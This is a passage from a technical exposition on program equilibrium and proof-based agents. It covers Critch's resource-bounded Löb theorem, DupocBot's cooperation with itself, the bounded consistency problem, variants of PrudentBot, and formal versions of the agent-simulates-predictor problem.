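The proof doesn't depend on the programs being alike, so FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate. They can also use different proof systems, as long as both systems include one in which this reasoning works. Other opponents may still exploit a FairBot with an unsound proof system, since the FairBot may prove that a defector cooperates.

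Like the agents with a halting oracle, FairBot can't run on an ordinary computer. Barasz and colleagues stated that versions with a limit on proof length would behave the same way, given the right parameters. MIRI later reported that some readers had doubted whether all the results would carry over to finite computations. Critch's version of Löb's theorem showed that they do for FairBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), still considered it unclear whether existing results in logic were enough to show this for the other programs in the 2014 work.

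### The theorem

Critch posted the theorem in 2016 and published it in a logic journal as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019). The following is the form that Critch and colleagues use. Let S be a proof system, and write □(n, P) for the statement that P has a proof in S of at most n characters. Let p[k] be a formula about a number k, which will usually be the program's proof budget. Let f be an increasing computable function that grows faster than lg k, the logarithm of k to base 2. Suppose that for some number k₁,

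⊢ (∀k > k₁) ( □(f(k), p[k]) → p[k] )

Then there is a number k₂ such that

⊢ (∀k > k₂) p[k]

Suppose S proves that p[k] is true whenever p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then S proves p[k] for every large enough k. The theorem is "parametric" because a single proof covers a family of statements, one for each k.

The proof works if f eventually exceeds every constant multiple of lg k, as k, k/2 and √k all do. Critch and colleagues define "grows faster than lg k" as eventually exceeding c × lg k for some positive constant c, which is too weak if c can be tiny. The statement p[k] contains the number k, which takes about lg k characters to write, so if f(k) is very small, a proof of that length is too short even to state p[k]. S could then easily prove that p[k] has no proof that short, and the premise would hold even for false statements.

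The theorem also requires four things of the proof system:

- **Expressive power.** S can write expressions for all computable functions.
- **Short numerals.** S can write the number k in at most a constant multiple of lg k characters.
- **Abbreviations.** A proof can introduce abbreviations partway through and expand them later.
- **Cheap checking.** There is a constant e\* such that for any proof of n characters, S has a second proof, of at most e\* × n characters, that the first one is valid.

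Critch's more general theorem replaces e\* × n with any increasing computable function of n. The faster this function grows, the faster f has to grow.

### Where the proof spends its characters

The argument follows Löb's proof, but every proof involved must stay within a length limit. It uses an auxiliary sentence ψ[k] with a smaller limit g(k), which can be f(k) divided by 2(1 + e\*), rounded down.

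1. Construct ψ[k] so that S proves it equivalent to "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]". A single proof covers every k. Applying it to a particular k takes a fixed number of characters plus a multiple of lg k, to write out k.
2. Suppose that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters. Adding the equivalence from step 1 gives a slightly longer proof of "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k]".
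3. By cheap checking, S also proves that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters. This takes up to about e\* × g(k) characters, more than any other step.
4. Joining the proofs from steps 2 and 3 gives a proof of p[k] with about (1 + e\*) × g(k) characters, which is half of f(k). The other half is enough for the fixed costs and the multiples of lg k once k is large. So p[k] has a proof of at most f(k) characters, and by the premise p[k] is true.
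5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p[k] is true. By step 1, this is equivalent to ψ[k]. S can carry out this reasoning for all large k in one proof of fixed length.
6. Applied to a particular k, that proof again grows only by a multiple of lg k, so for large k it fits within g(k). S can verify this calculation. It therefore proves that ψ[k] has a proof of at most g(k) characters, and p[k] follows.

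For example, suppose that f(k) = k, k is 1,000,000 and e\* is 9. Then g(k) is 50,000. In step 4, the assumed proof of ψ[k] takes up to 50,000 characters and checking it takes up to 450,000, which leaves 500,000 for everything else.

Slepnev's 2010 argument, on a wiki page with the same title as the post, already had this structure. It has twelve steps and six limits, n1 to n6, all smaller than the program's own limit, nmax. A commenter asked how Slepnev knew that such limits exist, since n1 might have to be larger than nmax whatever nmax is. The worry is reasonable, because n1 has to be large enough for a proof that mentions n1 and nmax. Such limits exist because S can write large numbers with few symbols. Doubling a limit doubles the room for the proof but adds only one binary digit to the limit. If S had to write numbers in unary, writing a limit would take as many symbols as the limit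 allows, and the proof would never fit.

The logician Pavel Pudlák had studied the lengths of similar proofs decades earlier. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch explained that Pudlák's work wasn't quite enough, because the agents' code often refers to the lengths of proofs about those same agents. Most of the new work went into solving this problem.

### DupocBot against itself

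The main example is DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It is FairBot with a proof budget of k characters. In outline:

```
def DupocBot_k(opponent):
    for proof in proofs_up_to(k):
        if proof ends in "opponent(DupocBot_k) == C":
            return C
    return D
```

Here C is cooperation and D is defection. Against a copy of itself, DupocBot(k) cooperates only if it finds a proof that the copy cooperates. It seems that such a proof would have to show that the copy finds a proof, which would have to show that the original finds a proof, and so on. No proof of k characters could contain this infinite regress, so the search should fail and both programs should defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty members what the program would do. After around five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% guessed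 that it defects.

The program is deterministic and its search is finite, so it returns only one answer, although both answers fit the code. If the programs cooperate, there might be a proof that they do, and if they defect, there is none. We also can't find the answer by working up from smaller budgets, as we could in a game with many rounds, because what DupocBot(k) does depends on what it can prove about DupocBot(k), not about a copy with a smaller budget.

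In fact, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. Let p[k] be "DupocBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)", and let f(k) be k:

1. Suppose p[k] has a proof of at most k characters. The search covers every such proof, so it finds one and the program returns C. Therefore p[k] is true.
2. Step 1 uses only the code, so S proves it for all k. This is the premise of the theorem.
3. The theorem says that S proves p[k] for all k above some k₂, with one proof of fixed length.
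4. For a particular k, stating k adds only a multiple of lg k to the length of this proof. For large enough k, the result is shorter than k characters, so both programs find a proof of p[k] and cooperate.

The regress doesn't arise because the proof never traces the search. It uses the sentence ψ[k], which refers to its own provability, and only one fact about the program, that it cooperates if a short enough proof exists. Critch and colleagues found this explanation somewhat unsatisfying because ψ[k] is hard to relate to what the agents do. They conjectured that a proof could refer directly to itself instead of using ψ[k].

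The same argument can't be made for defection, because DupocBot(k) doesn't search for proofs of defection and defects only when its search fails. The forum post *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that a short proof that one program cooperates leads to a short proof that the other does, but that this doesn't hold for proofs of defection, because the proof system can't prove that it won't find a contradiction.

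The function f is useful when a proof must be extended before a program can act on it. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which is a moral argument in Nesov's sense. When two such programs play each other, any proof of at most k/2 characters that both cooperate can be turned into a proof of the implication by adding a fixed number c of characters. The longer proof fits within k characters as long as k is at least 2c. The theorem's premise therefore holds with f(k) = k/2, and the programs cooperate for large k. The program also cooperates with DupocBot(k).

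### Why no opponent can exploit it

If S is sound, DupocBot(k) never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only after finding a proof that the opponent cooperates. This doesn't depend on the bounded theorem, so it holds for every opponent and every k. Two DupocBots with a large enough budget are therefore a program equilibrium. Each player gets 2, and neither can get 3 by switching programs, because that would require defecting against a DupocBot that cooperates.

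A small budget makes DupocBot less cooperative but no easier to exploit. Suppose the opponent is a program that ignores its input and always returns C. A budget of 10 characters is too small to write down the statement that this opponent cooperates, so DupocBot defects. Critch and colleagues expect a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, to be enough to prove a similarly simple fact in any reasonable proof language.

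DupocBot(k) also cooperates with many programs that are unlike it. Critch's theorem on cooperation covers, roughly, any opponent that always cooperates with agents whose cooperation is easy to verify. DupocBot(k) does not cooperate with an opponent whose code is too complicated to analyze within the budget, even if that opponent would cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reports that programs based on different robust methods of cooperation also cooperate with each other, but that none of these methods can achieve everything that Tennenholtz's identical-code test does in games with many players.

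Programs that make random choices can cooperate in a similar way. In another example from Critch and colleagues, a program tries to prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds a proof, it cooperates with probability q. For large k, two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 98% when q is 99%.

DupocBot is still impractical, since it tries every string up to its length limit. But the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. Critch and colleagues point out that if the programmers put the proof of mutual cooperation first, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. A commenter on Slepnev's post suggested that each program hand its proof to the other, which then only has to check it. For cases where the programmers haven't prepared a proof, Critch and colleagues proposed searching with the heuristics of existing proof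 software. They left open how much the two programs' code could differ before this stopped working.

### A concrete system and a machine-checked proof

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system with the four properties, but it doesn't show that any particular system has them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) specifies a particular system in full. It consists of PA, two additional symbols for cooperation and defection, and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1.

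They then checked the four requirements. The system can express every computable function because it contains PA. It writes numbers in binary, so its numerals are short. Their proof doesn't use abbreviations. They established the remaining requirement, on the length of a proof that another proof exists, only in a weaker form than Critch's. If a statement has a proof of n symbols, they showed that the system can prove this fact in a number of symbols bounded by a polynomial in n of degree 16, whereas Critch requires a bound that is a constant multiple of n.

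If g(k) were a fixed fraction of k, as in the example above, step 3 of the proof would exceed the budget, because a polynomial of degree 16 grows very quickly. But ψ[k] needs only a short proof, so g(k) can be much smaller, such as (lg k)². Checking then takes about (lg k)³² symbols, which is far less than k when k is large. Ignoring constant factors, (lg k)³² stays below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. A more careful choice of g(k) would lower this threshold, and the programs may well cooperate with much smaller budgets, since the bound is only an upper limit. Duclaux and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but don't calculate it.

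They also wrote the theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. The formalization has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI models wrote most of the code over about two months, and the authors designed the definitions and statements. A first part of 23,000 lines proved the bounded theorem and DupocBot's cooperation with itself, assuming that checking a proof takes few enough steps. Another 96,000 lines proved the polynomial bound, which made that assumption unnecessary. The proofs use only Lean's three standard axioms. To trust the results, a reader needs to check that ten definitions mean what they should, including those of proof length and of what a program plays.

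This shows that Löbian reasoning still works with a large enough limit on proof length, in a fully specified system and for programs that always halt.

### What the theorem offers an agent that has to choose

The theorem shows that when k is large, S proves statements that would be true if they had a short enough proof. Neither the theorem nor DupocBot's code refers to payoffs. Two DupocBots would still cooperate if mutual cooperation had a lower payoff than mutual defection, because their programmer made them search for a proof that their opponent cooperates. The same theorem shows that two copies of CupodBot(k), which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, both defect when k is large.

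The wiki page with Slepnev's proof gives an example of a single program that searches for a proof that it returns 1, and returns 1 if it finds one. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. With a large enough limit on proof length, it returns 1. If the programmer had put 2 first, it would return 2. A commenter on the post asked whether one could construct a second auxiliary sentence, for the output 2, and use it to prove that the program returns 2. The sentence exists, but the rest of the argument fails because a proof that the program returns 2 doesn't cause it to return 2. The program first searches for a proof that it returns 1, and might find one.

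In the 5-and-10 problem, the spurious statement F says that taking the $5 yields 5 and taking the $10 yields 0. F is true if it has a proof within the agent's budget of N symbols. By the theorem, F therefore has such a proof for every large enough N, and the agent takes the $5. An agent whose budget is too small to write down F takes the $10, so enough additional computing power makes the agent choose worse.

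Specialists have overlooked the same kind of spurious proof. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. The rule is meant to prevent exploitation, and they left it as an easy exercise to show that the program cooperates with an opponent that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k the program defects against every opponent. Suppose there is a proof, slightly shorter than k, that the program defects. Adding a few symbols turns it into a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because a conditional is true when its first half is false. The program finds this proof and defects. By the bounded theorem, it therefore does defect, whatever the opponent does.

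An agent can use the theorem to reach a good outcome if it looks for the right statement first. A comment under Slepnev's post describes players that search for proofs of joint outcomes in order of preference and do their part in the first one they can prove. If the best outcome is self-fulfilling for both players, they reach it. If it isn't, they move on to the next one, but the theorem alone doesn't guarantee that they will agree on it. Each player starts its second search only if its first fails, so a proof about what the other player does next has to include a proof that the other's first search found nothing.

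## The cost of proving that a search fails

DupocBot cooperates if its search succeeds and defects if it fails. To prove that it cooperates, it is enough to exhibit the proof it finds, but proving that it defects requires ruling out every string up to the limit. The same difficulty arises in proving that any program takes its fallback action, including players that look for proofs of joint outcomes in order of preference. Critch and colleagues left the design of one such player as an open problem, for a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The player should cooperate if it can prove mutual cooperation, defect if it can prove mutual defection, and encroach otherwise. It is unclear how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem to the second search, which starts only if the first one fails.

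If a search fails, S can always prove this by checking every string, but that proof is far longer than k symbols. Another program with the same budget can use the fact only if a much shorter proof exists.

### Three statements about a missing proof

Suppose a program searches for a proof of P with at most k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish three statements that are easy to confuse:

| Statement | What it means |
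|---|---|
| P has no proof of at most k symbols | The search for P fails |
| "Not P" has a proof of at most k symbols | S refutes P within the budget |
| S proves that P has no proof of at most k symbols | S certifies that the search fails |

If S is sound and refutes P, then P is false and the search fails. The search can also fail when P is true, if every proof of P is too long. S can prove that any failed search fails, but that proof may have more than k symbols.

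A short refutation of P doesn't provide a short certificate either. Take P to be 0 = 1, which S refutes in a few lines. To certify that the search for P fails, S has to prove that none of its own proofs of up to k symbols ends in 0 = 1, which means proving that it is consistent up to that length. Anyone who assumes that S is sound can skip this work, since a sound system never proves 0 = 1. But S can't prove its own soundness, so a program that relies on proofs in S can't use that assumption.

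### Why a certificate can exceed the budget

One might still hope that every failed search has a certificate within the same budget. Duclaux and colleagues refute this with a program they call AntiBot. In outline:

```
def AntiBot_k(opponent):
    for proof in proofs_up_to(k):
        if proof ends in "AntiBot_k(AntiBot_k) == D":
            return C
    return D
```

Against a copy of itself, AntiBot does the opposite of what it proves, like an agent with the diagonal step:

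1. Suppose AntiBot finds a proof that it defects against itself. It then cooperates, so S has proved a falsehood. S is sound, so there is no such proof of at most k symbols.
2. The search therefore fails, and AntiBot defects. The statement it was looking for is true.
3. Suppose that whenever a search up to k symbols fails, S can prove within k symbols what the program does as a result. Then S has a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects, which contradicts step 1.

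So any proof that AntiBot defects has more than k symbols. The argument doesn't show how many more symbols such a proof needs, or whether it is equally hard to prove that other searches fail.

### How long a proof of consistency has to be

Since 1979, logicians have studied the closely related question of how long a proof S needs to show that it has no short proof of a contradiction. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for each particular n, although by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove the single statement that Con(n) holds for all n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what is known about the length of these proofs. Harvey Friedman showed that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0 that depends on the system. If ε were 1/2, for example, a proof of Con(1,000,000)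 would need at least 1,000 symbols.

The lower bound comes from a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of at most k symbols". "AntiBot defects against itself" is such a sentence, so we can use it to see how the argument works. Suppose that S needs 9k symbols to check a proof of k symbols:

1. If there were a proof of k symbols that AntiBot defects, S could check it in about 9k more symbols and conclude that AntiBot cooperates. Together, the two proofs would give a contradiction of about 10k symbols.
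2. So Con(10k) implies that AntiBot defects. S can prove this implication for all k at once, and applying it to a particular k adds only a multiple of lg k symbols.
3. If Con(10k) had a proof much shorter than k, then S could prove within k symbols that AntiBot defects. We have seen that it can't.

A proof of Con(n) therefore needs at least roughly n/10 symbols. The bound is weaker if checking takes longer. Duclaux and colleagues proved a polynomial bound of degree 16 for checking in their system, and with that bound the same reasoning gives only about n^(1/16). The best lower bound that Pudlák reports is a constant multiple of n/(log n)², for systems with a rule for naming an object once it has been proved to exist.

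Friedman also asked whether Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length, and Pudlák showed that it does. Instead of checking every string, such a proof uses a partial definition of truth. A proof of n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and S can define truth for formulas of that complexity, although it can't define truth for all its formulas at once. S then proves that the axioms are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. Every line of a proof of at most n symbols is therefore true, so 0 = 1, which is false, can't be one of them. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) states both the lower bound of n^ε and the polynomial upper bound for PA. Pudlák improved the upper bound to a constant multiple of n for some systems that, unlike PA, can be finitely axiomatized.

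The lower bound also gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, as *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains. If S proved that Con(n) holds for all n, one could prove any particular case by filling in the number. That proof would take only a multiple of log n symbols, which is less than the lower bound of n^ε for large n.

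For two programs with the same budget, it matters whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. The known lower bounds are smaller than n, so they don't rule out such a proof, and the known upper bounds are too large to show that one exists. Even an upper bound of 5n would be too large. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem and, as far as they know, it is open.

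### DupocBot against CupodTrollBot

Duclaux and colleagues describe a simple match whose outcome depends on this problem. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot(k)'s. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. DupocBot's code differs from CupodBot's, so a sound proof system cannot prove them identical. CupodTrollBot's search therefore fails at every budget, and it cooperates with DupocBot.

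DupocBot, in turn, cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates. S easily proves that the two codes differ, but CupodTrollBot doesn't respond to such a proof. It cooperates because it finds no proof that the codes are the same. If S had a contradiction of slightly fewer than k symbols, a few more lines would turn it into a "proof" that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot would defect. DupocBot's proof therefore has to rule out contradictions of up to about k symbols:

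| Is there a proof of at most k symbols that CupodTrollBot cooperates? | DupocBot | CupodTrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | cooperates, gets 2 | cooperates, gets 2 |
| No | defects, gets 3 | cooperates, gets 0 |

DupocBot gets more if the proof is too long for it to find.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that if DupocBot finds its proof, then S proves Con(n), for an n only slightly below k, in only slightly more than k symbols. The differences are at most multiples of log k and (log k)². So showing that both programs cooperate for large k would also solve the bounded consistency problem. Conversely, showing that a proof of Con(n) in S always needs at least 2n symbols would imply that DupocBot defects for large k.

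The obstacle is the length of the proof, not the time needed to find out what CupodTrollBot does. DupocBot tries about as many strings as CupodTrollBot, so it could run CupodTrollBot's search in roughly the time its own search takes. But DupocBot's rule requires a proof of at most k symbols.

In a collection of twelve programs, the outcomes of 9 of the 78 pairings depend on whether a certificate of failure fits the budget. Duclaux and colleagues report these outcomes assuming that none fits, then repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption. They also simulated populations of eight of the programs, in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation under the first assumption and 959 did under the second, so the open question made little difference to the overall result in this experiment.

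### PrudentBot and the stronger system

Programs without a limit on proof length face a similar difficulty. FairBot, the unlimited version of DupocBot, cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could safely get 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
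- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. A program that always cooperates also cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. Barasz and colleagues showed that some test involving a third program is necessary. If a program's rule is a formula of provability logic that considers only how the opponent treats the program, and the program achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot, then it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates.

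The DefectBot test needs PA+1 to work on opponents such as FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that FairBot defects. PA+1 can, because it has the consistency of PA as an axiom.

PA can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but it can verify that PA+1 proves it, and therefore that FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test. The rest of PrudentBot's rule is the same as FairBot's, which is to cooperate if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. Löb's theorem then shows that the two cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with a copy of itself for the same reason, but it would not do so if it used PA for both conditions. Using a stronger system than PA+1 for the DefectBot test lets PrudentBot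 cooperate with more programs and is just as safe.

Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a proof budget exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that searches for both proofs in S, each at most k symbols long. It defects against a program that always cooperates, as intended. When it plays DupocBot or a copy of itself, both players cooperate if certificates of failure fit the budget, and otherwise both defect. Nobody knows whether the certificates fit, so nobody knows whether the program can cooperate with these players while exploiting unconditional cooperators, which is what made PrudentBot attractive.

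Duclaux and colleagues remark that a program with a budget can't move to a stronger system, only to a larger budget. This is true in their framework, where every program searches for proofs in S. But Pudlák points out that a system that proves another consistent can prove Con(n) for it in only a multiple of log n symbols. A limited PrudentBot that ran the DefectBot test in S plus the axiom "S is consistent" should therefore find the proof it needs well within k symbols. Keeping S and giving the DefectBot test a larger budget should also work, since Con(n) has proofs of polynomial length. But if two programs each need to certify that the other's longest search fails, they can't both have the larger budget.

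A larger budget may help little against an opponent that searches in a stronger system. Pudlák conjectured that a system has no polynomial-length proofs of Con(n) for considerably stronger systems. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) states the conjecture for a system T and the stronger system that adds the axiom "T is consistent". Pudlák expects this kind of claim to be extremely hard to prove because it would imply P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to check.

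### Exchanging the two actions

When DupocBot meets CupodBot, each program's action depends on what it can prove about the other's search, but the outcome doesn't depend on the bounded consistency problem. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates if k is large. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of one program gives the code of the other, which seems to suggest that they take opposite actions. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a defector.

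Critch and colleagues thought this argument wasn't quite valid, because exchanging cooperation and defection doesn't change the program that checks proofs. Suppose the proof system represents cooperation by 0 and defection by 1. A statement and its mirror image might then have proofs of slightly different lengths, so one search could succeed while the other narrowly fails.

Duclaux and colleagues chose their system S so that this can't happen. Its two symbols for the actions stand for 0 and 1, but no axiom fixes which is which. Exchanging the two symbols in every line of a proof gives another valid proof of the same length:

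- The axioms of PA don't contain these symbols, so they stay the same.
- S has the axiom about the two symbols in both orders, so the exchange turns one version into the other.
- The rules of inference work the same way for either symbol.
- Every symbol counts as one, so the length stays the same.

A statement therefore has a proof of at most k symbols exactly when its mirror image does.

The exchange also has to work for the names of programs. A statement in arithmetic refers to a program by a number that encodes it, and exchanging the action symbols doesn't change that number, so the mirror image of a statement about DupocBot would still be about DupocBot. Duclaux and colleagues instead use one number for both programs, together with a formula that fills in the actions from the two symbols. Exchanging the symbols then turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's.

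The outcome of the match now follows for every k:

1. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. These two statements are mirror images, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
2. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though S had proved that it cooperates. A sound system rules this out.
3. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

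Each program searched for a proof of a true statement, but neither statement has a proof of at most k symbols. Here we know that any proof that the search fails exceeds the budget, but whether this also holds in the match with CupodTrollBot is an open question. Unlike results that use the bounded version of Löb's theorem, this result needs no minimum budget. Duclaux and colleagues also checked it in Lean.

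The result settles the open problem from Critch and colleagues for S, but the conjecture covers large k in any proof system that meets a few general conditions. The symmetry argument doesn't prove the general conjecture, because it requires a proof and its mirror image to have exactly the same length. In a system that treats the two actions differently, one statement might have a proof within the budget while its mirror image does not. Only one search would then succeed, and the programs would both cooperate or both defect. S is still a reasonable choice, since neither program's code refers to payoffs and nothing else distinguishes the actions.

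The argument also doesn't apply to programs that aren't mirror images, such as DupocBot and CupodTrollBot. Soundness is enough to settle some of these cases. As the previous section showed, the program that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" always defects when k is large. A sound DupocBot therefore can't prove that this program cooperates, so both defect. This answers another question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

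They also asked what happens when CupodBot meets the program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", having ruled out only the outcome in which CupodBot defects and the other program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues could not rule out any of the other three outcomes, but showed how the result depends on which proofs the programs find. If the other program finds its proof, both cooperate. If it doesn't, but CupodBot proves that the other program defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CupodBot cooperates and the other program defects. Showing that either program finds its proof would again solve the bounded consistency problem.

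## Predictors weaker than the agent

The programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma matches mostly had equal proof budgets. In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem, called agent simulates predictor (ASP), in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and ends up poorer because of it. Drescher distilled the problem from Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios that Wei Dai and others had already discussed.

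In the Agent Simulates Predictor (ASP) problem, the predictor forecasts the agent's choice from a general understanding of its decision theory and computing power, without running its code. The agent can run the predictor's code to the end, so it can work out the forecast before it chooses. Once a UDT agent has derived the forecast, it assigns the forecast probability 1 whichever action it considers. Taking both boxes is therefore worth $1,000 more, as in CDT's argument. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so it forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly calculates that the box is empty, takes both boxes and receives $1,000. A program that always takes one box is easy to predict and receives $1,000,000.

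The forecast depends on the agent's code, which doesn't change during a run. This answers some readers' objection that the problem contradicts itself because the forecast depends on what the agent will do and yet stays the same whatever the agent does. In this story, the predictor correctly forecasts that the agent will take action 2.

### Slepnev's formal version

In 2011, Slepnev expressed the problem in terms of proofs. The agent is the one from 2010 with a budget of M symbols, so it returns the action for which it proves the largest utility. The predictor searches proofs of up to N symbols, where N is much smaller than M. In outline:

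```
def predictor():
    for proof in proofs_up_to(N):
        if proof ends in "agent()==1":
            return 1
        if proof ends in "agent()==2":
            return 2
    return 2

def world():
    opaque = 1000000 if predictor() == 1 else 0
    return opaque if agent() == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The predictor's proof system also has an axiom that the agent's system lacks, which states that the agent's system is consistent. Slepnev didn't specify at first what happens if the predictor finds no proof, but later suggested that the opaque box should stay empty, as in the last line of predictor().

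To derive the forecast, the agent needs a budget large enough to copy out the predictor's run. With an alphabet of 256 characters and N at 1,000, the predictor may have to check about 256¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, and M has to be larger than that. The predictor can't copy out the agent's run, but it doesn't need to, because there is a short proof of what the agent does:

1. The opaque box holds some amount X. The agent's search is long enough to reproduce the predictor's run, so the agent proves what X is.
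2. The agent therefore also proves that action 1 implies X and that action 2 implies X + 1,000.
3. Suppose the agent returns 1 anyway. It must then have found a proof that action 1 implies some utility Y of at least X + 1,000. But action 1 in fact yields X, so the agent's system would prove two different outputs for world().
4. The extra axiom rules this out, so the agent returns 2.

X is an unknown number in the proof, which doesn't include the steps of the agent's search, so the proof is well under N symbols long when N is large. The predictor finds the proof and leaves the box empty. The agent then proves that X is 0, compares 0 with 1,000, and takes both boxes.

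The diagonal step wouldn't run here, because the agent has no proof that it won't take action 1. The agent can verify that the predictor has proved "agent()==2", but that proof uses an axiom that the agent's own system can't establish.

Knowing the forecast puts the agent in the same position as if both boxes were transparent, as a commenter pointed out. The commenter compared four policies, each of which assigns an action to each possible forecast:

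| Policy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the forecast | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the forecast | $1,000 |
| Do what the predictor forecast | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | $1,001,000 or $0 |

It isn't obvious what the predictor would forecast for an agent that always follows its forecast, or for one that always defies it. Even so, the best policy is to take one box whatever the forecast, unless the predictor would forecast one box for a defiant agent with a probability above 1,000/1,001. An agent that chooses a policy before working out the forecast would get this right, but Slepnev's agent works out the forecast first and then compares actions. Slepnev replied that a diagram of this kind doesn't solve the main difficulty, which is how an agent should treat logical facts that it could derive but hasn't yet.

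### Two models with different proof systems

In 2015, LaVictoire described a model close to Slepnev's and another in which the agent does well. In each, one side uses PA and the other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound. The side with ZFC has the stronger axioms but searches only proofs of up to N symbols. The side with PA has more computing power and searches much longer proofs, long enough to write out the other side's whole run.

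Both models rely on a lemma. Suppose that a program P() returns 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a short proof that P() finishes within T steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

P() returns 1 if and only if PA proves that P() returns 1

One direction holds because ZFC proves that every theorem of PA is true. The other holds because a PA proof can write out the run of P() step by step, and ZFC can show in a few lines that such a proof exists. LaVictoire estimated the length of the ZFC proof at about log T. A program that searches all proofs of up to N symbols takes roughly 256ᴺ steps, but ZFC can write that number as a power using only about log N symbols.

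LaVictoire assumed that the length of the PA proof grows in proportion to T. A commenter pointed out that just writing out the program's memory at each of T steps can take about T² symbols. The argument still works if the side with PA has a large enough limit.

The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action named in the first proof it finds, or takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor tries to prove which action the agent will take, and fills the opaque box only if it proves that the agent will take that box alone.

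Suppose the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA:

1. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the predictor fills the box exactly when the agent takes one box. So ZFC proves that action 1 yields $1,000,000 and action 2 yields $1,000.
2. The agent looks for a proof that an action yields $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action and receive one of the amounts in step 1. ZFC would then have proved two different payoffs, so if ZFC is consistent, there is no such proof.
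3. It then looks for $1,000,000. For the same reason, there is no such proof for action 2. It finds the proof for action 1 and takes one box.
4. PA proves this by copying out the agent's run. The predictor fills the box, and the agent receives $1,000,000.

Now suppose the predictor uses ZFC and the agent uses PA:

1. By the lemma, ZFC proves that PA can work out the predictor's forecast, whatever it is.
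2. If the forecast is action 1, then PA proves that action 2 yields $1,001,000, which the agent looks for first. The agent can't come across a proof that action 1 yields that much before this, because it would take action 1 and receive $1,000,000, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So it takes both boxes.
3. If the forecast is action 2, the box is empty, and PA proves that action 2 yields $1,000. A proof of any higher payoff, or of $1,000 for action 1, would again make the agent act on a falsehood. So it takes both boxes.
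4. ZFC can go through these steps in a short proof. The predictor finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes and leaves the box empty, and the agent receives $1,000.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles* obtains the same two results when the extra power comes from extra axioms. It replaces PA with PA+Π1, which adds every true statement of the form "all numbers pass this finite check". "PA is consistent" is one of these, since it means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. "This program never halts" is another, so PA+Π1 behaves like a system that can consult a halting oracle.

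### Computing power or trust

LaVictoire's models swap both axioms and computing power at once, so the comparison alone doesn't show which matters. If we change one at a time, computing power appears to determine what the agent does, and the predictor's trust in the agent's system appears to determine whether the predictor can foresee it.

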